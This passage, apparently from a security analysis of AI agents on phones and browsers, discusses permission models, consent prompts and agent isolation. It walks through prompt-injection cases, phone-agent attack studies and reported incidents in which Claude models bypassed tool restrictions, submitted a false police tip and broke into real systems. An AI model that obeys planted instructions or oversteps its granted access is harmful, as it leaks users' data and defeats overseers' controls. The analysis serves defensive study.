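This limits how long access lasts, much as PORTICO does, but it doesn't distinguish between functions. If the mail app publishes functions for searching and forwarding, one approval covers both. Apple's system can prompt the user to confirm a single risky action, whereas on Android the assistant or the app has to do so. Google's overview also sets no rule for calls made while the phone is locked.

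Android keeps a record of each call for seven days. The fields utzcoz lists include the agent, the app, the time and a link to the conversation, but not the function or its arguments. After an attack, the user could find out that Gemini had used the mail app at 3:04 but would need other evidence to learn what it had done. The record can also show whether a call came from a user's query or a scheduled task. The agent supplies this label, so a call triggered by a stranger's email would presumably appear as a user's query.

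### Android agents in a separate window

If an app has no suitable function, an agent can fall back on the screen. Android has a facility for this too, and Google's *Android Computer Control* describes how it works:

1. An assistant that came preinstalled on the phone requests a session for up to six apps. It needs a privileged permission, and only one session can run at a time.
2. Android asks the user whether the assistant may automate those apps.
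3. Android runs the apps on a virtual display in the background. The assistant takes screenshots and sends taps, swipes and text.
4. The assistant can hand control to the user, or the user can take over.

The target app's developer does nothing and has no part in the decision. Zou and colleagues note that mobile systems have no standard way for an agent to prove its identity to an app, so the app can't distinguish the agent's taps from a person's.

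Android enforces some limits. According to utzcoz, the agent can never operate the system's permission screens, so it can't press "allow" for itself. In a strict mode, it can't leave the apps listed for the session. Android Enterprise's *Android 17 brings intelligent experiences and advanced safeguards for enterprise* adds that agents in a phone's personal profile can't reach apps in its work profile, and that administrators can turn automation off.

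These limits apply only to whole apps, leaving the assistant to handle the actions within them. Gemini uses this method for rides, food and groceries in selected apps, on Galaxy S26 phones in the US and Korea and Pixel 10 phones in the US. Google says in *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* that Gemini may hand control back to the user for passwords, payment details and final purchases. Gemini is also meant to ask before sending a message or changing a delivery address. If that rule worked as intended in the mail app, Gemini would ask before forwarding the private messages. But Google also warns that hidden instructions could make Gemini place an order without confirmation or send messages through an app's chat.

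Android does not start a session while the phone is locked. A comment in e Foundation's mirror of the Android source code describes this as a temporary error, after which the assistant can try again. A session can be set to keep its virtual display unlocked, so a task already running can presumably continue after the user locks the phone.

When an agent drives the screen, the user can watch it in a live view and take over at any moment. This is one advantage over declared actions, which run in the background, where the user can't watch them.

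### Aura

Zou and colleagues would give up screen reading altogether. In their design, Aura, a system agent plans the work but can't operate other apps. Each app has its own agent, which runs in a sandbox and accepts structured requests. A trusted part of the operating system, the Agent Kernel, handles every message between the agents.

Each agent has an identity card, which a registry run by phone makers and other parties signs. The card ties the agent to its developer, its app and the user's account, and it lists the most the agent may ever ask for. If *M* is that maximum and *N* is the set of permissions an agent needs for the current step, the kernel continues only if

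> *N* ⊆ *M*

A calculator's agent that requests the user's contacts fails this test immediately. If a request is within the limit but the agent doesn't yet have the permission, the kernel prompts the user to grant or deny it.

Like FIDES, the kernel also labels data from apps and websites as untrusted. It keeps this data out of any critical operation, such as a payment, until the user approves. A language model then compares the operation with the user's original request. Apple's advice follows the same order, with fixed limits before a model's judgment.

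Zou and colleagues tested Aura on 80 tasks from MobileSafetyBench, a set of safety tests for phone agents, and compared it with two versions of Doubao.

| | Doubao Standard | Doubao Pro | Aura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 26 of 35 | 27 of 35 | 33 of 35 |
| Average time for an ordinary task | 441 seconds | 513 seconds | 69 seconds |
| High-risk tasks in which the agent did harm | 19 of 45 | 18 of 45 | 2 of 45 |

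The results are good evidence that structured requests make agents more reliable. In one task, Doubao tried to send a text from a phone without a SIM card and reported success, although the screen showed that the message had failed. A function call would have returned an error.

These results are much weaker evidence about planted instructions. Ten of the high-risk tasks involved prompt injection, and both versions of Doubao resisted all ten. Aura's advantage came from the other 35, which covered risks such as private information and offensive content. In one of these, a memo contained a passcode and a note not to share it. Doubao forwarded the passcode, while Aura refused because its checking model detected the conflict. An agent that operates apps through the screen could use such a model too.

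The figures also don't show how much of the improvement came from replacing the screen, because the two systems differed in other ways. Doubao is a real product working on real screens, while Aura ran on a simulated phone with mock apps and used a different model, Gemini 3 Flash.

### The hotel booking through declared actions

Suppose the user's mail app publishes actions for searching and opening mail, and the messaging app publishes one for sending a text. The agent searches for "hotel" and opens an email in which a stranger asks it to forward the user's private messages to an outside address. The mail app publishes no forwarding action, so the agent cannot forward them even if the model tries to obey. Nobody has to write a policy for the task to get this protection.

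The stranger can adapt by asking the agent to search for recent private messages and text them to a number given in the email. The agent now needs only to search mail and send a text, which are the same operations it needs for the genuine task. Both developers have published them, and Android would confirm each time that the agent may use the app. Each call is legitimate, but together they leak the messages:

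> allowed(search mail) AND allowed(send text) does not imply allowed(send the mail to the stranger)

The share dialog doesn't have this gap because the transfer is itself the action, and both developers and the user agree to it. With declared actions, the mail developer agrees to give search results to an agent and the messaging developer agrees to accept text from one, but neither agrees to the transfer between the two apps or knows that the other app is involved.

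Blocking every such transfer would defeat the purpose of an agent. Google's example of a task across apps is finding a noodle recipe in Lisa's email and adding the ingredients to a shopping list, which also requires reading mail in one app and passing part of it to another.

Apple's risk check might catch the leak. Sending data out makes an action riskier, and Apple says such actions can do damage when the context is poisoned, so the system may well ask the user for approval. Aura would detect that the stranger's number came from an email and would require approval if it treated texting as a critical operation. But the hotel's address also came from an email, so the user would get the same approval request for the genuine text.

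A developer could narrow the gap by publishing a more specific action. If the mail app offered an action called "find a booking" that returned only the hotel's name, address and dates, the private messages would never enter the agent's context. But each such action suits only a few tasks, and someone has to think of it in advance.

Declared actions also make information flow control much easier on a phone. When the mail app returns search results as data, the runtime can label them by source before the model reads them. The recipient of a text is a separate argument, so the runtime can check the recipient's label independently. The two rules that Kolluri and colleagues use would then block the text to the stranger and allow the one to the friend.

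### Apps that publish little or nothing

The approach depends on developers taking part, and the record on Android isn't encouraging. According to a post on DEV Community, a site for programmers, Google has effectively abandoned two earlier attempts to connect apps to assistants: Slices, which showed pieces of an app inside the assistant, and Direct Actions, which let an assistant query the open app for available actions.

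Supporters can reply that developers now have more to gain. If people order rides by asking an assistant, a ride app that the assistant can't use will lose customers. Zou and colleagues expect apps to compete for such requests, and Google provides a tool that helps coding agents find features worth publishing and write the code. But Zou and colleagues note that large apps such as WeChat and Taobao resist agents that operate their screens, because those agents bypass the apps' recommendations and advertisements. Declared actions bypass them too, so some companies may not want to support either kind of access.

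Declared actions will probably still cover only part of what apps can do, even when developers are willing to provide them. On Apple's platforms, an intent becomes a tool for Siri's model by adopting a schema, so the available schemas limit what Siri can do in an app.

Publishing actions also creates a new place for hostile text. The agent's model reads each function's description, and Google lets developers add general guidance on how to use the app. A malicious developer could put instructions to the agent there, as the ride app did in the IsolateGPT test. Google requires developers to submit their apps before Gemini can use the functions, so it could check for such instructions then.

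The fallback to the screen is the most serious difficulty, because it can undo the protection in the hotel example. The mail developer left out forwarding, but that does not stop an agent that can operate the screen from pressing the app's forward button.

Gemini uses a connected app's published functions whenever they can do the task, and its screen automation doesn't work on apps that are available as connected apps. A mail developer who connected their app without publishing a forwarding function would therefore also keep Gemini from using the forward button. But this is Gemini's rule, and Android doesn't appear to enforce it. utzcoz found no connection between AppFunctions and Computer Control in the source code, so another manufacturer's assistant could call the mail app's search function and then open the same app on a virtual display to forward what it found.

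## Can a boundary around an agent stop misuse of granted authority?

An assistant that finds private messages through a mail app's search function and forwards them through the app's screen has permission for both steps. The four views disagree about how much of the danger comes from this kind of misuse of permitted access. Pirch and colleagues, who want to secure agents the way operating systems secure programs, mostly try to stop an agent from accessing things it should never have, such as another user's secrets or its own settings. Supporters of information flow control worry more about what an agent does with the mailbox it needs.

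Let *B* be the set of actions that a boundary lets an agent take, and *W* the set that the user would want. The boundary stops everything outside *B*. It leaves this:

> misuse of granted authority = *B* \ *W*

Misuse of granted authority consists of actions that the boundary allows but the user doesn't want. A tighter boundary allows fewer actions, but past some point it also blocks some that the user wants. Phones had this problem long before they ran language models.

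### Apps that borrow each other's permissions

An Android app without permission to send text messages can't send one itself, but it may be able to get another app to do it. Felt, Wang and colleagues studied this weakness in *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011). Permission re-delegation occurs when an app that has a permission performs a privileged task, without involving the user, for an app that lacks it. It is a confused deputy problem in which the deputy's authority comes from a permission the user granted.

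They surveyed 872 apps: the 16 core apps that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps and the 100 most popular paid ones. They counted an app as at risk if it held sensitive permissions and had an unprotected entry point that other apps could call. That was true of 320 apps, or 37 percent.

An app at risk doesn't necessarily have a flaw, so the researchers examined the system apps more closely. They traced paths from open entry points to protected functions, then tried to exploit them. They found 15 exploitable flaws in 5 of the 16 apps, and their tool probably missed others. The Settings app, for example, let any app on the phone switch Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or location tracking on or off, although its developers had meant only its own buttons to do this. None of these attacks broke the sandbox, because no app touched another's files or memory.

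Felt and colleagues proposed a fix called IPC Inspection, where IPC stands for inter-process communication, the messages that apps send each other. When a deputy *D* receives a message from a requester *R* at time *t*, the operating system cuts the deputy's permissions to those that both apps hold:

> *P*ₜ(*D*) = *P*ₜ₋₁(*D*) ∩ *P*ₜ₋₁(*R*)

If the requester can't send texts, the deputy can't send any while handling the requester's message. The system normally starts a separate copy of the deputy to handle it, so the copy the user is working with keeps its permissions. A prototype on Android stopped all the attacks the researchers had built. It also required no effort from the deputy's developer, who has little reason to fix a flaw that harms only the user.

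The rule doesn't protect an agent, because the hostile text arrives in a reply to the agent's own request. In the hotel task, the agent holds the broad permissions and sends the request, and the mail app's reply contains the stranger's email. Felt and colleagues deliberately exempted replies from the rule. They gave the example of an app that asks a barcode scanner to identify a beer and then looks up nearby bars that serve it. If the app lost its location permission on receiving the scanner's reply, the lookup would fail. They acknowledged that a malicious reply could mislead a privileged app but considered such attacks uncommon.

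Replies are an attacker's main way into an agent that reads mail and web pages. If Android extended the rule to replies and treated the stranger as the requester, the agent would lose the right to text the friend as soon as it opened the email. Felt and colleagues also left out cases where an app properly obtains data and then passes it to someone else, as the agent does when it forwards the private messages.

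### Accessibility services

Mayrhofer and colleagues count reading another app's screen and injecting input into it as attacks, but Android lets some apps do both through accessibility services. A screen reader for a blind user couldn't work without this access. The user has to turn on each service.

Malware has used this exception at scale, according to *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026). An attacker can disguise a malicious app as a utility and persuade people to turn on its accessibility service. The app then receives what they type into other apps, including password fields. The paper cites research covering thousands of apps that abuse accessibility services, and a demonstration in which an app used them to grant itself more permissions without the user's knowledge. Such an app doesn't need to break out of its sandbox, because the user has agreed to the access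 and the platform has granted it.

Google responded by tightening the rules. Mayrhofer and colleagues list restrictions on accessibility services among the biggest changes to user consent in Android, and explain that apps had abused these services even though users already had to consent to their use. Google Play also began requiring new apps and updates to target a recent version of Android, which lets Google remove functions that apps are known to abuse. These measures give malware fewer opportunities, but Google can't take away the ability to read the screen without breaking screen readers.

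*From Assistants to Adversaries* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that phone agents sold as ordinary Android apps mainly use the same accessibility services to read the screen and tap. The permission to use these services therefore doesn't distinguish a useful agent from spyware, or a useful tap from one caused by a stranger's email.

### Why separating websites did not protect browser agents

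The same-origin policy keeps one website's scripts away from another's data, but in January 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits showed that this helps little when an agent is part of the browser. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* describes attacks on several such products, which the firm did not name because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure.

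In one attack, an attacker's text led the agent to open another site where the user was logged in, read private information there and leak it. The same-origin policy didn't block this because no script on one site tried to access the other. The browser made the request for the agent and automatically attached the user's cookies, the small pieces of data by which a site recognises a logged-in visitor, so the request looked like an ordinary visit by the user. The model's context then contained both the private data and the attacker's text, and the same-origin policy doesn't apply there.

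Websites have assumed that a browser carrying a user's login is acting on the user's wishes. Attackers exploited a similar assumption long before AI agents through cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes the victim's browser send a request to a site that trusts that browser. Web developers have defenses against this attack, but Trail of Bits found that agents brought back much the same weakness.

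A second attack worked within a single site, Instagram. The researchers sent a user a malicious direct message. When the user asked the agent to summarize the page or the latest message, the agent also collected contact names or pieces of other messages. It could then leak them through a request to an outside server or, if it could operate the page, through Instagram's chat. Even perfect separation between websites wouldn't stop a leak through the chat, because the hostile text, the private data and the means of sending it all belong to the same site. The hotel email has the same structure.

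Trail of Bits suggests running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins. A hijacked agent couldn't read the user's private accounts or act as the user. But the agent also couldn't do most of what people want it to do, unless they logged in again inside the separate browser.

The firm's longer-term proposal is to extend the same-origin policy to the agent's context. The browser would keep a list of the sites and files whose content the agent had read, and limit its requests accordingly:

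| Origins in the context | Requests the agent may make |
|---|---|
| None | Any |
| One | Only to that origin |
| Two or more | None |

This rule would stop the leak between sites, because the attacker's page and the private page would both be on the list, but it would permit the leak through Instagram's chat. If the hotel task ran in a browser, the boundary would be in the wrong place. The agent could still do harm by forwarding private mail from the mail site, but it couldn't do the useful step of texting the address, because that requires a separate messaging site.

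### Phone agents and a hostile app on the same phone

Phone agents also face danger from other apps. Wu and colleagues tested nine agents, including five research frameworks and four unnamed commercial products, some of which were built into the phone's system. The attacker controlled an innocent-looking app that had no administrator rights but might have had the user's permission to draw over other apps.

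The researchers identified 11 points where such an attacker could interfere, across the language model, the screen and the functions that Android provides. The worst agents were vulnerable to eight kinds of attack, and all nine failed when the hostile app placed a transparent layer over another app or showed an unexpected pop-up. In both cases, the agent treated whatever was on the screen as part of the app it was supposed to be using. The effects ranged from a derailed task to leaked data and complete control of the agent's actions.

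Zhang and colleagues looked more closely at five open-source agents: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. Each runs on a computer and controls the phone through Android's debugging connection, which Google built for developers. The researchers put a malicious app on two ordinary phones, one running Android 14 and the other Android 15, and ran each attack 20 times per agent. They used the model each project recommended, or a close substitute if it wasn't available.

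The next table groups their seven attacks by the assumption that failed. Two of the attacks fall under the first assumption.

| What the agent's design assumed | Agents affected | Successes in 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| A screenshot shows only what a person can see | All five | 18 to 20 where the paper gives counts |
| A login page belongs to the app the agent opened | All five | 20 |
| No other app can change a screenshot before the agent reads it | All but MobA | 19 or 20 |
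| Only the keyboard app receives the text the agent sends it | Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM, MobA | 20 |
| No accessibility service is recording what the agent types | All five | 20 |
| The model's text is safe to include in a command on the computer | All but Open-AutoGLM | 20 |

These numbers are far higher than the success rates of a few percent in recent prompt-injection competitions, but several of them measure something easier. For hidden text, Zhang and colleagues counted a success when the model could read the words, whether or not it would have obeyed them, and their main test phrase was harmless. They counted altered screenshots in a similar way. These results show that a hostile app can get a message to the agent that the user can't see, but not how often a modern model would act on it. The result for the fake login page is stronger, because all five agents tried to enter the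 user's login details.

Some of the failures are ordinary boundary faults. MobA avoided the altered screenshots by sending each image straight to the computer instead of saving it on the phone. Open-AutoGLM encoded its text so that it was harmless in a command. Android can also restrict a message to apps signed by the same developer, which would keep other apps from reading the typed text. A supporter of the operating-system view would expect these failures to be well-known engineering mistakes with established fixes.

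Correcting these faults matters because a single one can undo the protection of a whole phone. In a demonstration against AppAgent, the user asked the agent to message a friend, but a malicious app changed what the agent saw, and the agent ran the attacker's command on the user's computer. The app never had to leave its sandbox because the agent acted on its behalf, much as Android's system apps had once carried out requests for apps without permissions.

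The fake login page is a harder case. The user had given the agent a password to enter, and the agent entered it in the wrong place. According to Zhang and colleagues, Android offers third-party agents no trustworthy sign that a screen is genuine. They recommend checking before each action that the app in the foreground is on a list of apps the task should involve. This check is also a boundary, and it would probably catch a fake login page that came from a different app.

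A boundary around the agent wouldn't catch hostile content inside the right app. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker could hide instructions in a picture and send it through a messaging service, without installing anything on the victim's phone. The attacker could also be the app's own publisher. *When Agents See Differently* (2026) describes publishers who build changes into an app before releasing it, so that the app keeps steering any agent that uses it while people notice little. The paper is about malicious apps, but a legitimate shop might be tempted to do something similar to sell more. In either case, the agent would be in an app the user had approved, using buttons it had permission to press.

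### Unintended actions without an attacker

An agent can also misuse its access when nobody is trying to mislead it. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
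- It worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it used for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. The Ukrainian article *Anthropic Cannot Reliably Control Its AI-Based Agents* (Sizov, 2026) says the agents had been given problems that required searching for material online.

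The tip submitted through a police web form is the clearest misuse of granted authority. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 contacted a local police department about a homicide and wrote, "I may have information regarding this case." It left the name and contact fields empty. The tip, which went to the Philadelphia police, was false. Anyone may use such a form, so the site had no grounds for rejecting the tip, and a network allowlist that included the site would have let it through.

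In the other three categories, Claude got past a limit that somebody had set. These cases support the operating-system view more than the attacks on browsers do, because better limits could have stopped many of the actions. A research agent mostly needs to read, and a proxy that allowed reading but blocked submissions would also have stopped the police tip. But such limits can fail too. Claude found that it could use link shorteners, which were permitted, to get around a restriction on the fetching tool.

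Label checks might also have blocked the tip, because the agent's context would have counted as untrusted once it had read the open web. But that reason is unrelated to the problem, since no outsider had asked for a false report.

Anthropic responded by imposing a boundary. Sizov reports that the company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can monitor and control its agents. He adds that Anthropic doesn't yet think its alignment training, which teaches models how to behave, is sufficient for skills such as search and computer use. Evaluations can run offline, but an agent needs internet access to book a hotel for a customer.

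### How far boundaries limit the damage

Supporters of boundaries can accept all of this and reply that a boundary still limits how bad a mistake can get. Good evidence for this comes from Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four earlier and more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

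One of them also shows how a loose boundary can mislead a model. Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. The model acknowledged in its written reasoning that the company was real, but treated it as part of the exercise, partly because it could reach the company from the exercise's network. That open connection also made the attack possible. When the researchers replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

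Boundaries can limit quantity as well as access. Felt and colleagues noted that a permission could have a spending limit, such as five dollars' worth of text messages. An agent that can send only one text per task can't forward a whole mailbox, and one with a small budget can't empty a bank account. Enforcing these limits doesn't require judging whether a particular message or payment is right. They work best where harm grows with volume, but they don't stop an agent from giving away a login code in a single text.

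The remaining risk therefore depends on the agent's job. In the tests on OpenClaw and similar agents, sandboxes stopped most attacks on the host computer, so a coding agent that works on a copy of a project can do little lasting harm outside that copy. An agent that handles someone's mail and money has the most valuable things inside its boundary. It still needs the boundary, but the boundary can't be its main protection. Anthropic similarly calls secure infrastructure only one of several necessary layers for its own models, and says that Claude should behave properly when the others fail.

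### A test that would separate the two dangers

Most of these studies report whether an attack worked. To settle the dispute, researchers would also need to know whether a narrower grant would have stopped it without stopping the task. They could start with a large set of everyday tasks and find the smallest set of rights with which an agent still completes each one reliably. They would then attack the agent twice, once with the user's full authority and once with the smallest workable grant, and compare the harm:

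> remaining share = harm with the smallest workable grant / harm with full user authority

If the share of harm that uses rights the task requires were near zero, most of the danger would lie in excess access, and the operating-system view would be largely right. If the share were near one, users would need protection that follows data or checks results. The share would probably differ between coding and personal mail, so a single average could hide the most useful finding.

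The attacks would have to adapt to what the agent does, as *MobileProbe* shows. Older tests place hostile content at one fixed point, so an agent that takes another route never meets it. MobileProbe waits until the agent reaches a suitable page, inserts the content there, and then uses a program to check what happened. In experiments on three types of phone agent, the fixed tests covered too few situations and could underestimate the risk. MobileProbe's benchmark has 83 cases, 44 with hostile text and 39 with fake dialogs inside an app. Of the 83, 47 involve several apps and 36 stay within one. Those 36 are especially relevant here because isolating apps from each other does not stop an attack that stays within one app.

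The measure of harm would need to include wrong content, such as the false hotel address, because otherwise narrow grants would look safer than they are. It would also need to account for severity, since one leaked medical record can do more harm than a hundred unwanted calendar entries.

Attack tests can't measure how often agents misuse their access on their own. To find out, companies would have to search records of real use. Anthropic has run a similar search on transcripts from tests and training. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four, so counts from such searches are best read as minimums.

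Phone makers could run a similar study with users' permission, but Android's record of agent activity would first have to include the function an agent called.

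## Does a user's approval still count as consent?

A boundary has to allow the actions an agent's job requires, so the obvious way to catch a bad one is to ask the user first. In the hotel example, the phone could ask the user before the agent forwarded private messages to a stranger, and the user would presumably say no. This would restore the user's own answer, U(*a*), which the agent's output had replaced. But the answer counts as consent only if a person gave it, the question described the action correctly, and the person was paying attention.

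### Android's principles for asking

Mayrhofer and colleagues call meaningful consent from users by far the hardest kind to achieve. They list these principles:

- **Ask rarely.** People who get a yes/no prompt for every action stop reading the prompts.
- **Use plain words.** Someone without technical knowledge should understand what the answer will do.
- **Prefer pickers to broad grants.** Android's Contacts Picker lets a user share one contact with an app instead of the whole address book.
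- **Don't hand users a difficult problem.** Android blocks some behaviour it considers too risky, even if expert users would like to have it.
- **Let people undo decisions.** A user can withdraw a permission or remove the app.

Before Android 6, an app got all its permissions when the user installed it. Google then moved requests for sensitive permissions to the moment of use because people weren't equipped to decide at installation. It later added permissions that apply only while the app is in use, and one-time permissions. An app can't show a prompt for some of the riskiest permissions, such as installing other apps, so the user has to find the setting and turn it on.

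Agents make most of these principles harder to follow. The hotel task takes at least four tool calls: one to search, two to open emails and one to send a text. Someone who gave an agent ten such tasks a day would have to answer at least forty permission prompts if the phone asked about each tool call. A picker still works for choosing the friend, but the user asked for help to avoid picking out the right email. Users can withdraw a permission later, but that doesn't undo a message the agent has already sent.

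Mayrhofer and colleagues also want the system, rather than individual apps, to enforce consent decisions. An agent that asks "Shall I send this?" in its own chat window relies on itself to enforce the user's answer. That safeguard can fail, as Google acknowledges when it warns that hidden instructions could make Gemini place an order without confirmation.

### When pressing the button is the permission

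Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, in *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), proposed a way to obtain consent without a separate question. A person who presses the camera button in a chat app has already shown that they want to take a picture. A prompt at that point seems unnecessary and teaches people to ignore prompts. In their design, the press itself grants the permission:

1. The app reserves a space on its screen for a camera button, which the researchers call an access control gadget.
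2. A trusted part of the system, the resource monitor, draws the button and receives the press.
3. When the user presses it, the monitor takes one picture and passes it to the app.
4. The app never gets access to the camera itself, so it can't take another picture later.

The kernel has to protect both the button and the press. An app can't draw over the button or change how it looks. The button works only after it has been fully visible in one place for at least 200 milliseconds, so an app can't move it under a finger that is already coming down. The kernel also accepts presses only from physical devices such as the touchscreen, and no app can generate input for another.

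When the user starts recording a video, the permission lasts until they stop. Other kinds of access, such as a backup every 12 hours, happen without any user action and are harder to limit. Roesner and colleagues would let the user schedule some of this access in advance. Only 5 percent of the popular Android apps they examined needed permanent access to something the user owned. They also ran two user studies, with 139 and 186 people, and report that their design matched users' expectations better than existing systems did.

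### An agent that can press the button

The design depends on software being unable to press the button, but a screen-driving agent works by pressing buttons. If the system counted an agent's taps as the user's, a planted instruction could lead the agent to press the camera gadget, and the monitor would then hand over a picture that no person had asked for.

The kernel could mark each tap with its source and refuse to treat injected taps as permission. Android already stops agents from using its own permission screens. But a mail app draws its own forward button, and Android doesn't treat pressing it as granting permission.

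The delay between request and action is also a problem. Roesner and colleagues found that access is easy to limit when it happens the moment the user presses a button. An agent asked to find a hotel may act for several minutes on that one instruction. The 2012 design does accept some spoken commands as permission. For example, the kernel recognises "Take a picture" and connects it to one operation. A request to an agent also comes from the user, but a model has to work out which operations it implies, and by then the model may have read the stranger's email.

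Roesner and colleagues focused on when an app gets access and which app gets it. They left the question that matters most for the hotel agent, what data passes between apps, to other methods such as information flow control.

### A confirmation only a person can give

To get a real answer from the user, the phone needs an input that the agent can't produce and a screen that it can't draw. A trusted confirmation could combine them like this:

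1. The runtime holds the agent's call before it takes effect.
2. A protected part of the system shows the recipient and the content, which it takes from the call itself.
3. The user approves with a fingerprint or face check.
4. The system ties the approval to that exact call and cancels it if the recipient or the content changes.

Phones already have suitable sensors. Android counts a biometric system as secure only if an attacker who controls the platform, or even the kernel, can't read the raw data or feed in false data to influence the result. An agent that can only inject taps has much less power than that attacker. Since Android 11, developers have also been able to choose which types of authentication their apps accept, according to Mayrhofer and colleagues.

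In the consent rule, this adds a term H(*a*), which is true only if a person has seen the action *a* and approved it:

> allowed(*a*) only if G(*a*, *c*) AND H(*a*) AND D(*a*) AND P(*a*)

Planted text can still affect which actions the agent proposes, but it can't supply the approval.

Who writes the description matters as much as the fingerprint. If the model writes it, a planted instruction could make the model describe the private messages as "hotel details for Anna", and the user would approve something other than what the agent was doing. This is hard to prevent when the agent drives the screen, because the system has no recipient to display, so the mail app would have to request the confirmation itself.

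Even an accurate description of the action may not be enough for consent. Suppose the fake booking email gives the wrong address, and the user sees a screen requesting approval to text "14 Harbour Road" to Anna. The user asked the agent because they didn't know the address, so they have no reason to refuse.

### How often people approve

The best-known figures on approvals come from coding agents, because they have asked for so many. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93 percent of permission prompts. The company has warned of "approval fatigue", in which people who constantly approve requests stop paying attention to them.

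Anthropic responded by asking users for approval less often. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands run without a prompt if they stay within set limits, which cut prompts by 84 percent in the company's internal use. Anthropic later added an "auto mode", in which a second model decides whether an action can go ahead. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed tool calls but not the tool results, so text on a web page can't reach it directly.

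The 93 percent figure is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *g* the share of good requests that users approve and *b* the share of harmful ones they approve:

> approval rate = (1 − *h*) × *g* + *h* × *b*

If one request in a thousand is harmful, the approval rate differs by only 0.1 percentage points between a user who catches every harmful request and one who catches none. A careful developer with a good agent might well approve 93 percent of its requests. To find out whether approval protects anyone, researchers need to measure *b*, the share of harmful requests that users approve, by showing people harmful requests and counting how many they accept.

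### Which phone actions need a person

To ask for approval less often, a phone needs criteria for when to ask. *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024), a study by Apple and the University of Washington, classifies phone actions by their consequences. Twelve experts helped develop the categories in workshops. The categories cover effects on the user and on other people, whether the action can be reversed, and whether the user can check that it worked.

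The researchers then asked 15 people to use real apps through a remote phone and record actions they wouldn't want an agent to perform on its own. This produced 250 recordings, of which 209 were complete enough to use. Trained annotators sorted them into three levels:

| Level | What the user wants | Share of recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The agent can act without asking | 26.8% |
| Moderate | The user confirms or sees a summary first | 49.3% |
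| Significant | The user takes over | 23.9% |

Participants had looked for risky actions, so these shares don't describe ordinary phone use. The same annotators also rated samples from two older collections of phone tasks, AndroidControl and MoTIF, which consist mostly of browsing and searching. They rated only 7.8 percent of the AndroidControl tasks and 1.9 percent of the MoTIF tasks as at least moderate. A phone that requested approval only for those tasks would interrupt about one task in 13 in AndroidControl and one in 54 in MoTIF. The rate in real use probably falls between these figures and the much higher rate in the new recordings.

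Zhang and colleagues also tested whether five models could predict the level. A version of GPT-4 did best, scoring 58 percent when given screenshots, the list of categories, worked examples and instructions to reason step by step. That isn't much better than a program that always answers "moderate", which would score 49 percent on the same recordings. The models often overestimated the danger. For example, GPT-4 rated clearing an empty calculator history as "significant".

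These are 2024 models, and current ones would probably do much better. The disagreement between people is harder to fix with a better model. The first two annotators agreed 95 percent of the time on the overall level, but only 55.5 percent of the time on whether and how someone could reverse an action. The answer can depend on timing. Some apps let people take back a message for two minutes, and a customer can easily cancel an order before it ships but has to return it afterwards.

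### Meta's Muse and a journalist's messages

A dispute in September 2026 showed that even a single, very broad permission can be unclear. Jason Aten, a writer for *Inc* magazine, claimed that Meta's AI agent Muse had read and uploaded the message history on his Mac without his permission.

Since macOS 10.15, apps have needed the user's consent to open files in places such as Documents, Downloads and iCloud Drive, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. Full Disk Access is a single permission that lifts these restrictions and also covers mail and messages.

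In *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, Heer (2026) compares the accounts of what happened. An app needs Full Disk Access to read the message database, which macOS protects. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said Muse also needs a second permission, its own Messages Connector.

The rest is in dispute. Aten said he had explicitly declined to connect Messages but later found the connection switched on in Muse's settings. In a follow-up article, he seemed to suggest that Muse could still read his messages after he had turned Full Disk Access on and then off again. If so, macOS itself might have a security fault, but Aten did not describe the sequence clearly. The developer Jeff Johnson tried to reproduce the events and concluded that, if Muse uploaded the database, Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point.

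Johnson's conclusion doesn't settle whether Aten consented, because it doesn't establish how the Messages setting came to be on or whether Aten understood that a permission named after the disk included his conversations. A user can turn on a setting without agreeing to everything it allows, which is why Android's principles call for plain wording and narrow choices.

### Apple's announcement and macOS 27.3

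On October 2, 2026, Apple announced that it would add controls to Full Disk Access. It said some developers were using the permission in ways that exposed files, mail, messages and browsing history without users' full understanding, and that more autonomous agents would increase the risk. Users would still be able to grant the permission, but only with "very explicit user action".

Heer reads the October announcement as a response to Aten's claim. That is a reasonable guess, but *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (Pogorelec, 2026) connects the announcement to other events, including the break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models during security tests. The announcement therefore isn't evidence that Muse did what Aten described.

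Apple also said Full Disk Access existed so that backup apps could work. Voorhees (2026) called this "nonsense" in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*. The apps with this permission on his Mac included launchers, a file manager, a football game and Apple's own Pixelmator Pro. He agreed with Apple about the danger from agents but worried that new limits would damage useful software.

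The details came on November 16 with a test version of macOS 27.3. In macOS 27.2, one switch called "Device Control and Data Access" had let an app send email, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control any other app, as Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, reports. Apple split it into Accessibility, for assistive technology, and System & App Protection Override, for apps that control other apps. Apple's *If an app asks for Full Disk Access* sets out the new choices:

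| | Full Disk Access | System & App Protection Override |
|---|---|---|
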